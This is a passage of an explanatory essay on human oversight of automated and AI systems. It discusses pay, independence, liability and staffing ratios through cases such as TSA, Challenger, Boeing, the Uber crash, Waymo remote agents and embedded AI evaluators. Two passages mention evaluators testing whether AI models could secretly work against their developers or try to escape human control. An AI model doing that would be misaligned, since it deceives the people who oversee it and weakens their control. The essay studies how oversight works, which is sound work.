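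The tests were not always secret, either. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) found that screeners consistently did better in checkpoint tests run by airports' own staff than in those run by teams from headquarters. A screener at one airport said that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers reused the same bag. About 80 local teams also built their own test items, which varied in difficulty.

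TSA's testers had to record whether each failure came from a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill, or the screener not treating a procedure as important. Those records could have shown whether pay and motivation were part of the problem, but the headquarters testers GAO observed said they chose one of the three causes by default after ruling out the other two. GAO found the guidance inadequate.

### The 2023 pay rise

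TSA raised its screeners' pay in 2023. The share who left in a year fell from 17.1% in 2022 to 8.6% in 2024, according to Everett Kelley's *TSA Modernization* (2026). If the 2022 rate stayed constant, the average screener would stay about six years. At the 2024 rate, the average would be nearly twelve years, compared with less than ten months in 1999.

Kelley is president of the screeners' union and was arguing against plans to use more private contractors. The union also signed a new contract with TSA in May 2024, which may have persuaded some people to stay, and by then Americans in general were quitting their jobs less often. Pay probably explains part of the fall in departures, but we can't tell how much from the figures.

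Stopping pay had the opposite effect. During a government shutdown in late 2025, screeners worked for 43 days without pay, and about 1,110 left, 25% more than in the same period of 2024. In a second shutdown, from February 2026, the share absent on a given day rose from under 2% to 11% by mid-March, and at least 1,000 more screeners quit. Some screeners could not afford transport or childcare. TSA was also trying to cancel the union contract during these months, so missed pay was not the only reason to leave.

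The TSA case is therefore fairly good evidence that pay affects which officers stay, but much weaker evidence that it affects how well they detect threats. Kelley argues that experienced officers detect threats that new recruits miss, which is probably true when most recruits have worked there for only a few months. It is less obvious that an officer with twelve years' experience detects more than one with six. TSA could check by comparing how the two groups respond to threat images inserted into the X-ray display.

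### What makes oversight work good

Higher pay would not have made the screeners' work less monotonous. Faas and colleagues looked at the quality of the work itself in their study of the eight tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. They used a framework of five features of good oversight work, which they had adapted from a general psychological model of good jobs in their earlier workshops on AI grading.

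| Feature | What it means | What the tutors experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | The work uses varied skills and has a purpose | Most found it repetitive, though some enjoyed learning from it |
| Mastery | Overseers understand the AI and their role, and get feedback | They were unsure what the assistant should do and whether their comments helped |
| Autonomous | Overseers can choose how and when to work | They mostly could |
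| Relational | The work connects them with colleagues and the people it affects | They felt distant from students and, at first, from one another |
| Tolerable | The load is manageable and roles don't conflict | They could manage the load but doubted it was worth the effort |

The tutors had taken the job to help students, and reading transcripts didn't feel like helping them. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One noticed having treated something as a problem in one conversation and as acceptable in another.

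In the ninth week the researchers added five features to the tutors' screen, which let them filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, message students, and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' earlier comments. Tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. All but one rated their mastery higher afterwards, and the other's rating did not change.

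Messages to students were anonymous and students could not reply, so the messages created little connection. The tutors praised the sharing page in discussion, but all but one rated the task as equally or less relational than before. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page made tutors more aware of what the job still lacked. With only eight people, the mismatch between comments and ratings could also be due to chance.

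The tutors were largely right to doubt their impact. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their comments before using them, so the comments changed the assistant only once during the term. A better screen could have shown the tutors this, but it could not have increased their impact or settled what counted as a good answer. Faas and colleagues conclude that someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave, or each tutor will apply a different standard.

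Making the work more rewarding could also weaken oversight. Some tutors enjoyed learning from how the assistant answered students, which gave the task a purpose even when their comments changed nothing. But Faas and colleagues warn that an overseer who learns from the system how to judge answers may lose some of the independence needed to criticise it.

The study is too small to show how common these experiences are. All eight tutors worked on one course at one university, seven were men, and they used the new screen for only about three weeks. The researchers changed the screen and the assistant in the same week, with no comparison group, just as the tutors' own coursework was getting heavier. In a larger course, researchers could tell half the tutors each week what their comments had changed, then compare how many planted errors each half caught.

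## Authority, independence and blame

The eight tutors could comment on the AI assistant but could not change it themselves, and a better screen or a higher wage would not have given them that power. A job can give an overseer the formal authority to stop a system without the freedom to use it. It can also make the overseer liable for harm without giving them that authority or freedom.

Suppose the welfare agency gives its contractor an "overrule" button and adds a contract clause that makes the contractor pay part of the compensation when a claimant wins an appeal.

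| Condition | What it means | The contractor's position |
|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | The rules let the overseer stop or reverse the system | Has it, because of the button |
| Practical freedom | The overseer can use that power without suffering for it | Lacks it, because each overruling takes time from the quota |
| Independence | The people being checked don't control the overseer's pay, career or information | Lacks it, because the manager who bought the system also renews the contract |
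| Liability | The overseer pays, in money or punishment, when harm occurs | Has it, because of the clause |

If the agency removed the button and kept the clause, the contractor would have only the liability. The agency would then have someone to blame for wrong decisions but no better chance of preventing them.

### NASA's safety staff before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

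On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching in the cold. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice during a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and the team that made the main decisions during the countdown didn't have one either.

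After four test flights, NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982. Several safety offices then shrank or lost functions, apparently because managers thought routine flights needed less checking. At Marshall, the safety workforce fell while the number of flights rose. NASA's chief engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. One spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%.

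The safety offices also lacked independence. Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most of the safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for getting the shuttle ready to fly.

Nobody in these offices noticed that a fault was getting worse. Inspectors found O-ring trouble in this type of joint on one of the first nine flights, then on more than half of the next sixteen. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance, told the Commission that NASA had the data, but nobody had put it together in a way that revealed the trend.

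NASA had a formal way to stop a launch. After severe damage to a seal in 1985, Marshall placed a "launch constraint" on the next six flights, which meant the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. But Marshall's booster manager, who was also responsible for getting the boosters to fly, could waive the constraint and did so every time. Marshall did not tell the managers above it that the constraint existed.

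The Commission thought an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. This is plausible but uncertain. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers' objections, and a safety representative with no more authority than the engineers might have fared no better. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal while following NASA's rules. Safety staff could have come to accept it too. In 1983, a safety director at the Johnson Space Center submitted the change that ended the duty to report flight safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers.

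### The reforms and the loss of Columbia

After the accident, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's top official. Marshall and Kennedy moved their reliability and quality staff out of engineering, and every centre's safety director now reported to the centre's director. NASA planned to enlarge its own safety workforce by 24% in 1987 and another 35% in 1988. It put astronauts in several senior safety posts, which probably gave the offices more prestige. It also set up a channel for staff and contractors to report hazards without going through their managers.

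In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that year that NASA's safety organisation still wasn't independent. The Rogers Commission had intended the organisation's head to run the safety work, but the head set policy and gave advice instead. The safety offices that served the shuttle programme got most of their money from that programme, so they depended on the managers they were supposed to challenge.

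While Columbia was in orbit, engineers worried about the foam asked for images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. Safety representatives attended the meetings this time, which fixed the most obvious failure of 1986, but they had been given neither a reason nor the resources to disagree. The Board found that they went along with the other participants' analysis when they should have questioned it.

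The Board recommended a separate technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive technical requirements. Under that rule, Marshall's booster manager could not have waived the launch constraint, as he did six times.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA, which regulates American aviation, has long let some employees of aircraft manufacturers certify designs on its behalf. There is a good case for this, because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not hire enough people to repeat their work. But these employees have to judge the work of the company that pays them.

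Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers, who reported their technical findings directly to FAA staff. In 2009 Boeing moved to Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing then chose the engineers, subject to FAA oversight, and they reported to managers in a Boeing unit that dealt with the FAA. The engineers could still refuse to approve a design, so their formal authority had barely changed, but they had lost some of their independence.

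In 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who did this work. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, 39% of respondents had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing had removed an engineer in this role from the 737 MAX programme after the engineer insisted on stricter tests of the system that puts out engine fires.

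Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Some of Boeing's FAA-authorised engineers knew about the test and did not tell the FAA.

The evidence is not strong enough to blame the crashes on the change in reporting lines alone. Nobody has compared how many design faults the engineers caught before and after 2009, and the FAA's own staff also failed to understand the software. The survey is better evidence of a loss of practical freedom, since more than a quarter of respondents feared the consequences of using a right they formally had.

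In 2020 Congress made it unlawful for managers to interfere with these employees and gave the FAA a say in their appointment. This doesn't seem to have been enough. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of them, and about a third described problems such as pressure or a lack of independence. In 2024 an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings used to decide whom to lay off first.

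### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest human is blamed despite having had limited control over the system, while the reputations of the system and its makers survive. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

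The idea applies to the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

Until late 2017, Uber put two people in each test vehicle, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. It then cut the crew to one person, who had to do both jobs. Uber saw the second person's job as mainly recording data, but a colleague in the next seat also makes it harder for the operator to look at a phone.

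The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Uber's driving system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system kept changing how it classified her, including from a vehicle to a bicycle, and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever its own system was driving. It had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The system did not warn Vasquez until about 0.2 seconds before the crash.

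Vasquez had been looking at a phone instead of the road, and the NTSB named this as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their growing complacency as contributing factors. Uber's managers could review video of the operators but rarely did.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

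The case fits Elish's theory imperfectly. Vasquez could brake or steer at any time, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. That is much more control than the contractor with no "overrule" button has. But Uber chose the braking delay and the staffing level, and research on vigilance had long suggested that a person alone in a car that nearly always drives correctly will stop paying attention. Uber's choices made Vasquez's lapse much more likely, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

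### Whether liability makes overseers careful

Some people would say that prosecuting Vasquez was useful even if singling out one person was unfair. An operator who knows a colleague got a criminal record has a strong reason to put the phone away. If nobody is personally liable, each person can assume someone else will catch the error.

The argument works best when the overseer also has real authority. American aviation rules, for example, make a flight's captain directly responsible for its safety and give the captain the final say over its operation. A captain who thinks the weather is too dangerous can refuse to take off, so the fear of liability pushes the captain towards a choice that is available.

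The contractor's position is different. Suppose the contractor reviews 400 cases a day, 220 days a year, and 1% of the AI system's outputs are faulty, or 880 a year. If one missed fault in a thousand leads to a claim that costs the contractor $5,000, missing all of them would cost $4,400 a year on average. Catching 70% would save about $3,100. But finding a fault takes five minutes of reading, and a contractor who spent that long on every case would finish fewer than 100 a day and lose the job. A careful contractor is therefore worse off than a careless one. The agency could raise the penalty until careful contractors were better off, but then few people would accept the job at that wage.

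Liability can also make people more cautious without making them more accurate. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease. When states directly limited doctors' liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. The extra care doctors had provided for fear of lawsuits seems to have done little for patients. In signal detection terms, that fear had lowered doctors' threshold for acting without improving their ability to tell who needed treatment.

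Punishment also gives people a reason to hide mistakes. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA modelled its hazard-reporting channel on that system. A similar compromise seems sensible for AI overseers. An employer could discipline someone for ignoring a clear duty they had the time and power to perform, and protect anyone who reports an honest mistake.

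### Safety staff inside AI companies

AI companies' own safety staff, such as evaluators and governance staff, are often well paid, highly skilled and respected by their colleagues. Their main weakness is a lack of independence. The company sets their priorities, can dismiss them, and often pays them partly in shares, which may lose value if the staff delay a launch.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Most internal safety staff would fail that test. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is a co-founder of the company. Managers would find a co-founder harder to ignore than NASA's managers found Marshall's safety office, but a co-founder also has more to lose if the company falls behind.

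In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company cited a "breach of trust", and the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests above safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). They also said the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but colleagues who believe the researchers may keep quiet about their own doubts even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals.

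SB 53, a 2025 California law, bars large AI developers from retaliating against staff who assess catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger. It doesn't give those staff the authority to stop a launch.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the lab

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access". The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

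Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that a bill could have a better chance once Democrats take control of Congress in January.

Some outside evaluators already work inside AI companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have workspace and equipment at Anthropic. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access.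 Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of that promise because each organisation gets only what its own assessment needs.

| | Who employs them | What they can stop | Who controls what the public learns | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety staff | The AI company | Sometimes a launch, through internal approval | The AI company | The AI company |
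| METR at Anthropic | A nonprofit | Nothing directly | METR writes the report; Anthropic can redact certain categories and decides what falls in them | Anthropic, because it is voluntary |
| Apollo at OpenAI | An outside evaluator | Nothing directly | Apollo writes the report; OpenAI can request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI, because it is voluntary |
| Bank supervisors in the US | The regulator | Their agency can order a bank to change its conduct | The regulator, which keeps most findings confidential | The regulator |

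METR and Apollo cannot force anyone to do anything, so their influence depends on what they can tell the public. Redactions therefore weaken them more than they would weaken bank supervisors, who publish very little but whose agency can force a bank to act.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, was the first big test. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks. Anthropic could not change this conclusion, but it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information, although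 METR got more access than it had expected.

A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that Anthropic had a commercial reason not to publish the material but could still share it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne has a good point, because regulators in many industries see trade secrets without publishing them, and a second reader with no ties to METR could check whether the evidence supports its conclusion.

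METR's independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that some METR staff have close social ties to AI company employees and that the organisation has only about 35 people. METR refuses cash from AI companies for its services but accepts valuable free use of their models. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to donors who have invested in Anthropic. Some of this is guilt by association, and METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic. After Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, according to Brinsa. Anthropic can also simply ask METR to leave, which seems a stronger objection, though Gyges ranks it last.

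Using other evaluators would not automatically fix this. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture, and the two have had a partnership since 2025 to help companies adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture is too large to depend on one AI company, but its staff may still hesitate to embarrass a partner.

Good experimental evidence shows that it matters who chooses and pays the checker. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much random assignment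 would achieve alone. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on evaluators' funding, access and independence by 15 December.

If the government employed the evaluators, an AI company could no longer dismiss them, but their own superiors could still overrule them. Carmen Segarra worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as an examiner inside Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and later alleged that her superiors had pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 and denied that the finding was the reason. In 2014, ProPublica and *This American Life* published recordings she had made, which suggested that some supervisors were reluctant to confront the bank.

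Amodei's November outline would also let the government block risky training, so somebody could act on an evaluator's warning, but an official would still have to decide which warnings justify a block. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) warns that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An embedded evaluator who thinks a model is too dangerous to train further has only a judgement to offer, which a company or an official can overrule much more easily than a pollution inspector's reading above a legal limit.

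## Staffing ratios and workload

An overseer with real authority and independence can still miss a fault in one system while attending to another. How often this happens depends largely on the staffing ratio, the number of systems, cases or outputs each overseer is responsible for. Employers have a strong reason to raise the ratio, because an AI system that needs its own full-time overseer saves little on wages.

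### How many systems one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the highest workable ratio. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", which is how long it can run unattended. The number of robots one person can supervise, or "fan-out", is then

fan-out = (neglect time / time each check takes) + 1

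If an AI agent can run alone for 27 minutes and each check takes 3 minutes, an overseer can check nine other agents before the first needs attention again, and so can supervise ten in total. This total, called fan-out, falls to 3.7 if each check takes 10 minutes, so the overseer can supervise three agents with a little time to spare.

Ten agents is the maximum, and a sensible target would be lower. With ten, the overseer would be checking every minute of the day, with no breaks and no time to remember what each agent was doing. The formula also doesn't account for missed faults. Skimming each agent's work for one minute instead of reading it for three would raise fan-out to 28, but the oversight would probably be worse.

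Neglect time is also hard to define for AI agents. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used the time a robot can act before it needs a new command, and pointed out that people may not want to leave a robot alone even when it can carry on by itself. An AI agent can make a serious mistake in its first five minutes and then work for hours without asking for anything. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, propose a model that predicts fan-out more accurately than models based on neglect time.

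Anthropic's engineers may already be past their fan-out, the number of agents one person can check. Their agents spend most of their sessions waiting for a human, and the fan-out formula predicts such waits when one person runs more agents than that.

### Why waits grow before the overseer is fully busy

The fan-out formula assumes that systems need attention one after another at regular intervals. Real requests bunch together, so some have to wait even when the overseer has enough time on average to handle them all.

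The simplest model of an overseer's workload has one person reviewing requests in the order they arrive. Requests arrive at random times, averaging λ an hour, and the overseer can review an average of μ an hour. If review times follow an exponential distribution, the average wait before a review starts is λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours. For reviews that average 3 minutes, μ is 20.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the overseer is busy | Average wait |
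|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |

An increase from 16 to 19 requests an hour adds less than a fifth to the workload but almost quintuples the wait. At the lower rate, the overseer is idle for 20% of the day. That idle time keeps the wait down to 12 minutes, though a manager may see it as room for more work.

If every review took exactly 3 minutes, the waits would be half as long. The 57-minute wait is a long-run average that takes days to reach, so waits would be shorter if the overseer started each shift with an empty queue. Tiredness and breaks would make the waits longer.

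People also change how they work when a queue builds up. An overseer with 15 requests waiting can clear them faster by reading less of each one. The queue then shrinks, but the overseer misses more faults, and a manager who tracks only waiting times would see an improvement.

Sharing the work is a better way to shorten waits. If ten overseers take requests from a single queue that receives 160 an hour, each still has 16 an hour on average, but the average wait drops from 12 minutes to about 37 seconds because someone is usually free when a request arrives. This assumes the requests are independent of one another.

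### Remote operators of driverless cars

Waymo's remote agents work from a shared pool and are not assigned particular cars to watch. When a car sends a question, an agent answers it, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per agent, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging.

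Whether 43 cars per agent is too many depends on how often the cars need help, which Waymo has not disclosed. Its cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 miles an hour on average. If a car needed 30 seconds of an agent's time every 10 miles, the 70 agents would be busy 28% of the time. At every 3 miles, they would be busy about 94% of the time, with little room for a surge in requests.

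In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless vehicle companies how often their remote staff intervene. All seven refused to answer, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which also notes that no federal standards cover this work. Waymo withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential business information, even though it had published the two numbers above. Waymo also says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers, so the number of requests would overstate the agents' workload.

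The companies' replies include some details about working conditions. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), remote staff for Aurora's driverless trucks work 12-hour shifts. Tesla's remote staff spend about seven and a half hours of each shift in the seat. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time, and suspends their certification when they make a mistake. In a letter that Markey published with Interiano's, the robotaxi company Zoox says that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will put fewer cars into service if they are overloaded. That policy limits the number of systems running to what the overseers can handle, whereas the contractor is given 400 cases because that is how many there are.

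Self-driving cars don't always reject dangerous advice from remote staff. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. Companies stress that remote staff only advise and that a car will reject dangerous advice, which makes a high ratio of cars to staff seem less risky.

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) recommend at least one remote safety officer for every three fully autonomous taxis. No final version had appeared by October 2025. In August 2026, China announced its first mandatory safety standards for highly automated vehicles, which take effect in July 2027 (Cheng, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*).

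The ratios in China's guideline and Waymo's practice differ fourteenfold, but they apply to different jobs. Chinese safety officers must be able to take control of a vehicle in an emergency, while Waymo's agents mostly answer questions. An officer who takes over one car cannot watch the other two at the same time, so even three cars may be too many. A low ratio doesn't guarantee attention either, since the Uber operator in Tempe was distracted with only one car to watch.

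### When every car needs help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the spike in requests created a backlog and delayed responses.

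Cars that were waiting for an answer blocked the streets. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, though some may be counted twice. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters, including some on their way to the substation fire. At a hearing in March, Waymo again declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars.

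Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Staffing arithmetic supports that view. If 1,000 cars requested help at once and 70 agents each spent 30 seconds per request, the agents would clear the queue in about seven minutes. If blocked streets made each request take five minutes, the agents would need more than an hour.

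The requests would also depend on one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free particular cars first. An agent who takes the next request in the queue and sees only that car cannot work out the right order.

A staffing ratio based on an ordinary day is a poor guide to how many overseers are needed when they matter most. Overseers can share a queue only if requests arrive independently, but a power cut, network failure or faulty software update affects many systems at once. AI agents that run on the same model can also fail together, because a new kind of input that causes one to make mistakes is likely to do the same to the rest.

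More staff would not fix every failure of this kind. Gioino (2026) reports that more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that one passenger's calls for help from the car's screen disconnected automatically. At one officer for every three cars, Baidu would have needed at least 34 officers for 100 cars, but they could have done little from their desks if the cars no longer responded to commands. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that China then suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles and told local governments to strengthen safety reviews.

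### Anaesthesiologists who cover several operations

The formulas predict that oversight gets worse as the ratio rises, but they can't show by how much in a real workplace. Some of the best evidence comes from American operating theatres, where an anaesthesiologist often supervises several operations at once while a nurse anaesthetist or trainee stays with each patient. Like an overseer of AI agents, the anaesthesiologist moves between processes that mostly run well without them.

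*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) compared about 579,000 patients who had major surgery between 2010 and 2017. The records came from 23 hospitals in 18 US states, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality and significant*. The researchers matched similar patients and operations, and grouped them by how many operations the anaesthesiologist covered on average. They counted patients who died within 30 days or had a major complication.

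| Operations covered at once | Patients who died or had a major complication |
|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% |

The top and bottom rows differ by about one extra patient in every 145. This small risk per patient adds up to a large total because American hospitals perform millions of operations a year.

The ratios were not randomly assigned, so other factors could explain part of the gap. A hospital might have each anaesthesiologist cover more operations on days when it was also short of nurses and surgeons, and matching patients would not correct for that. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, agrees that others need to replicate the result, according to the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload*.

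A 2012 study by Richard Epstein and Franklin Dexter suggests how a higher ratio could cause harm. They used a year of records from one hospital to find when an anaesthesiologist would have needed to be in two places at once. This would have happened on 35% of days with two operations per anaesthesiologist, and on 99% with three. Most of the clashes came before 8 a.m., because the day's first operations all start at about the same time, so a hospital could reduce them by staggering its start times, without hiring anyone.

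### Poultry inspectors and faster lines

Federal inspectors look at every chicken carcass in American slaughterhouses for signs of disease and contamination. Traditionally, up to four of them stood along a line and each inspected up to 35 birds a minute, or one every 1.7 seconds. In 2014 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) let plants choose a system in which company workers remove defective birds first. A single federal inspector at the end of the line then looks at up to 140 birds a minute, or one every 0.43 seconds. USDA has let some plants run at 175 a minute.

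USDA had a serious argument for the change. Inspectors cannot see *Salmonella*, however long they look at a carcass. With fewer inspectors on the line, others could take samples and check hygiene elsewhere in the plant. USDA predicted this would prevent nearly 5,000 illnesses a year.

Critics doubted the evidence for the idea. USDA had tested it in pilot plants since the late 1990s, but GAO reported in 2013 that USDA had not thoroughly evaluated the plants' performance over time. Consumer groups and the inspectors' union also objected that the sorting had passed to workers whose employer loses money on each bird they reject. Boeing's certification unit had the same weakness.

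USDA could directly measure how well inspectors spot visible disease at each line speed by sending birds with known defects down the line and counting how many they catch. Comparing *Salmonella* rates under the two systems would not settle the dispute, because plants chose whether to join, and contamination also depends on their supplier farms and the chemicals they use to wash the birds. Even a fair comparison would reveal little about visible disease, which line inspectors are there to find.

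A separate dispute concerns injuries to plant workers. Researchers working for USDA reported in 2025 that the risk of muscle and joint injuries rose with the number of pieces each worker handled per minute, not with line speed itself. That number also depends on how many workers the plant puts on the line, so a limit on line speed alone would cover only half of the ratio.

### Sign-off at extreme volume

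An employer can assign each reviewer so many cases that they sign without checking anything. In many US states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home, and it supports its case with a sworn statement from someone who has checked the loan records. After the 2008 financial crisis, lenders had far more of these cases than usual. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC, testified that he signed as many as 10,000 such documents a month without verifying their contents. Newspapers called this "robo-signing".

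A full-time worker who handles 10,000 documents a month has about one minute for each, close to the 72 seconds available to the hypothetical contractor who reviews benefit decisions. In 2012 five large mortgage companies, including GMAC's parent, agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion over robo-signing and other abuses.

As lenders argued, most of these borrowers probably had stopped paying, so the missing checks rarely changed the outcome. The same would be true of skipping almost any check for rare errors. The sworn statement existed to protect the few borrowers whose payments the lender had lost or recorded wrongly, and employees who signed every document without checking it could not identify those cases.

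Cigna's doctors reportedly spent even less time, averaging 1.2 seconds on each health insurance claim that software had marked for denial. One doctor reportedly denied about 60,000 claims in a month. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

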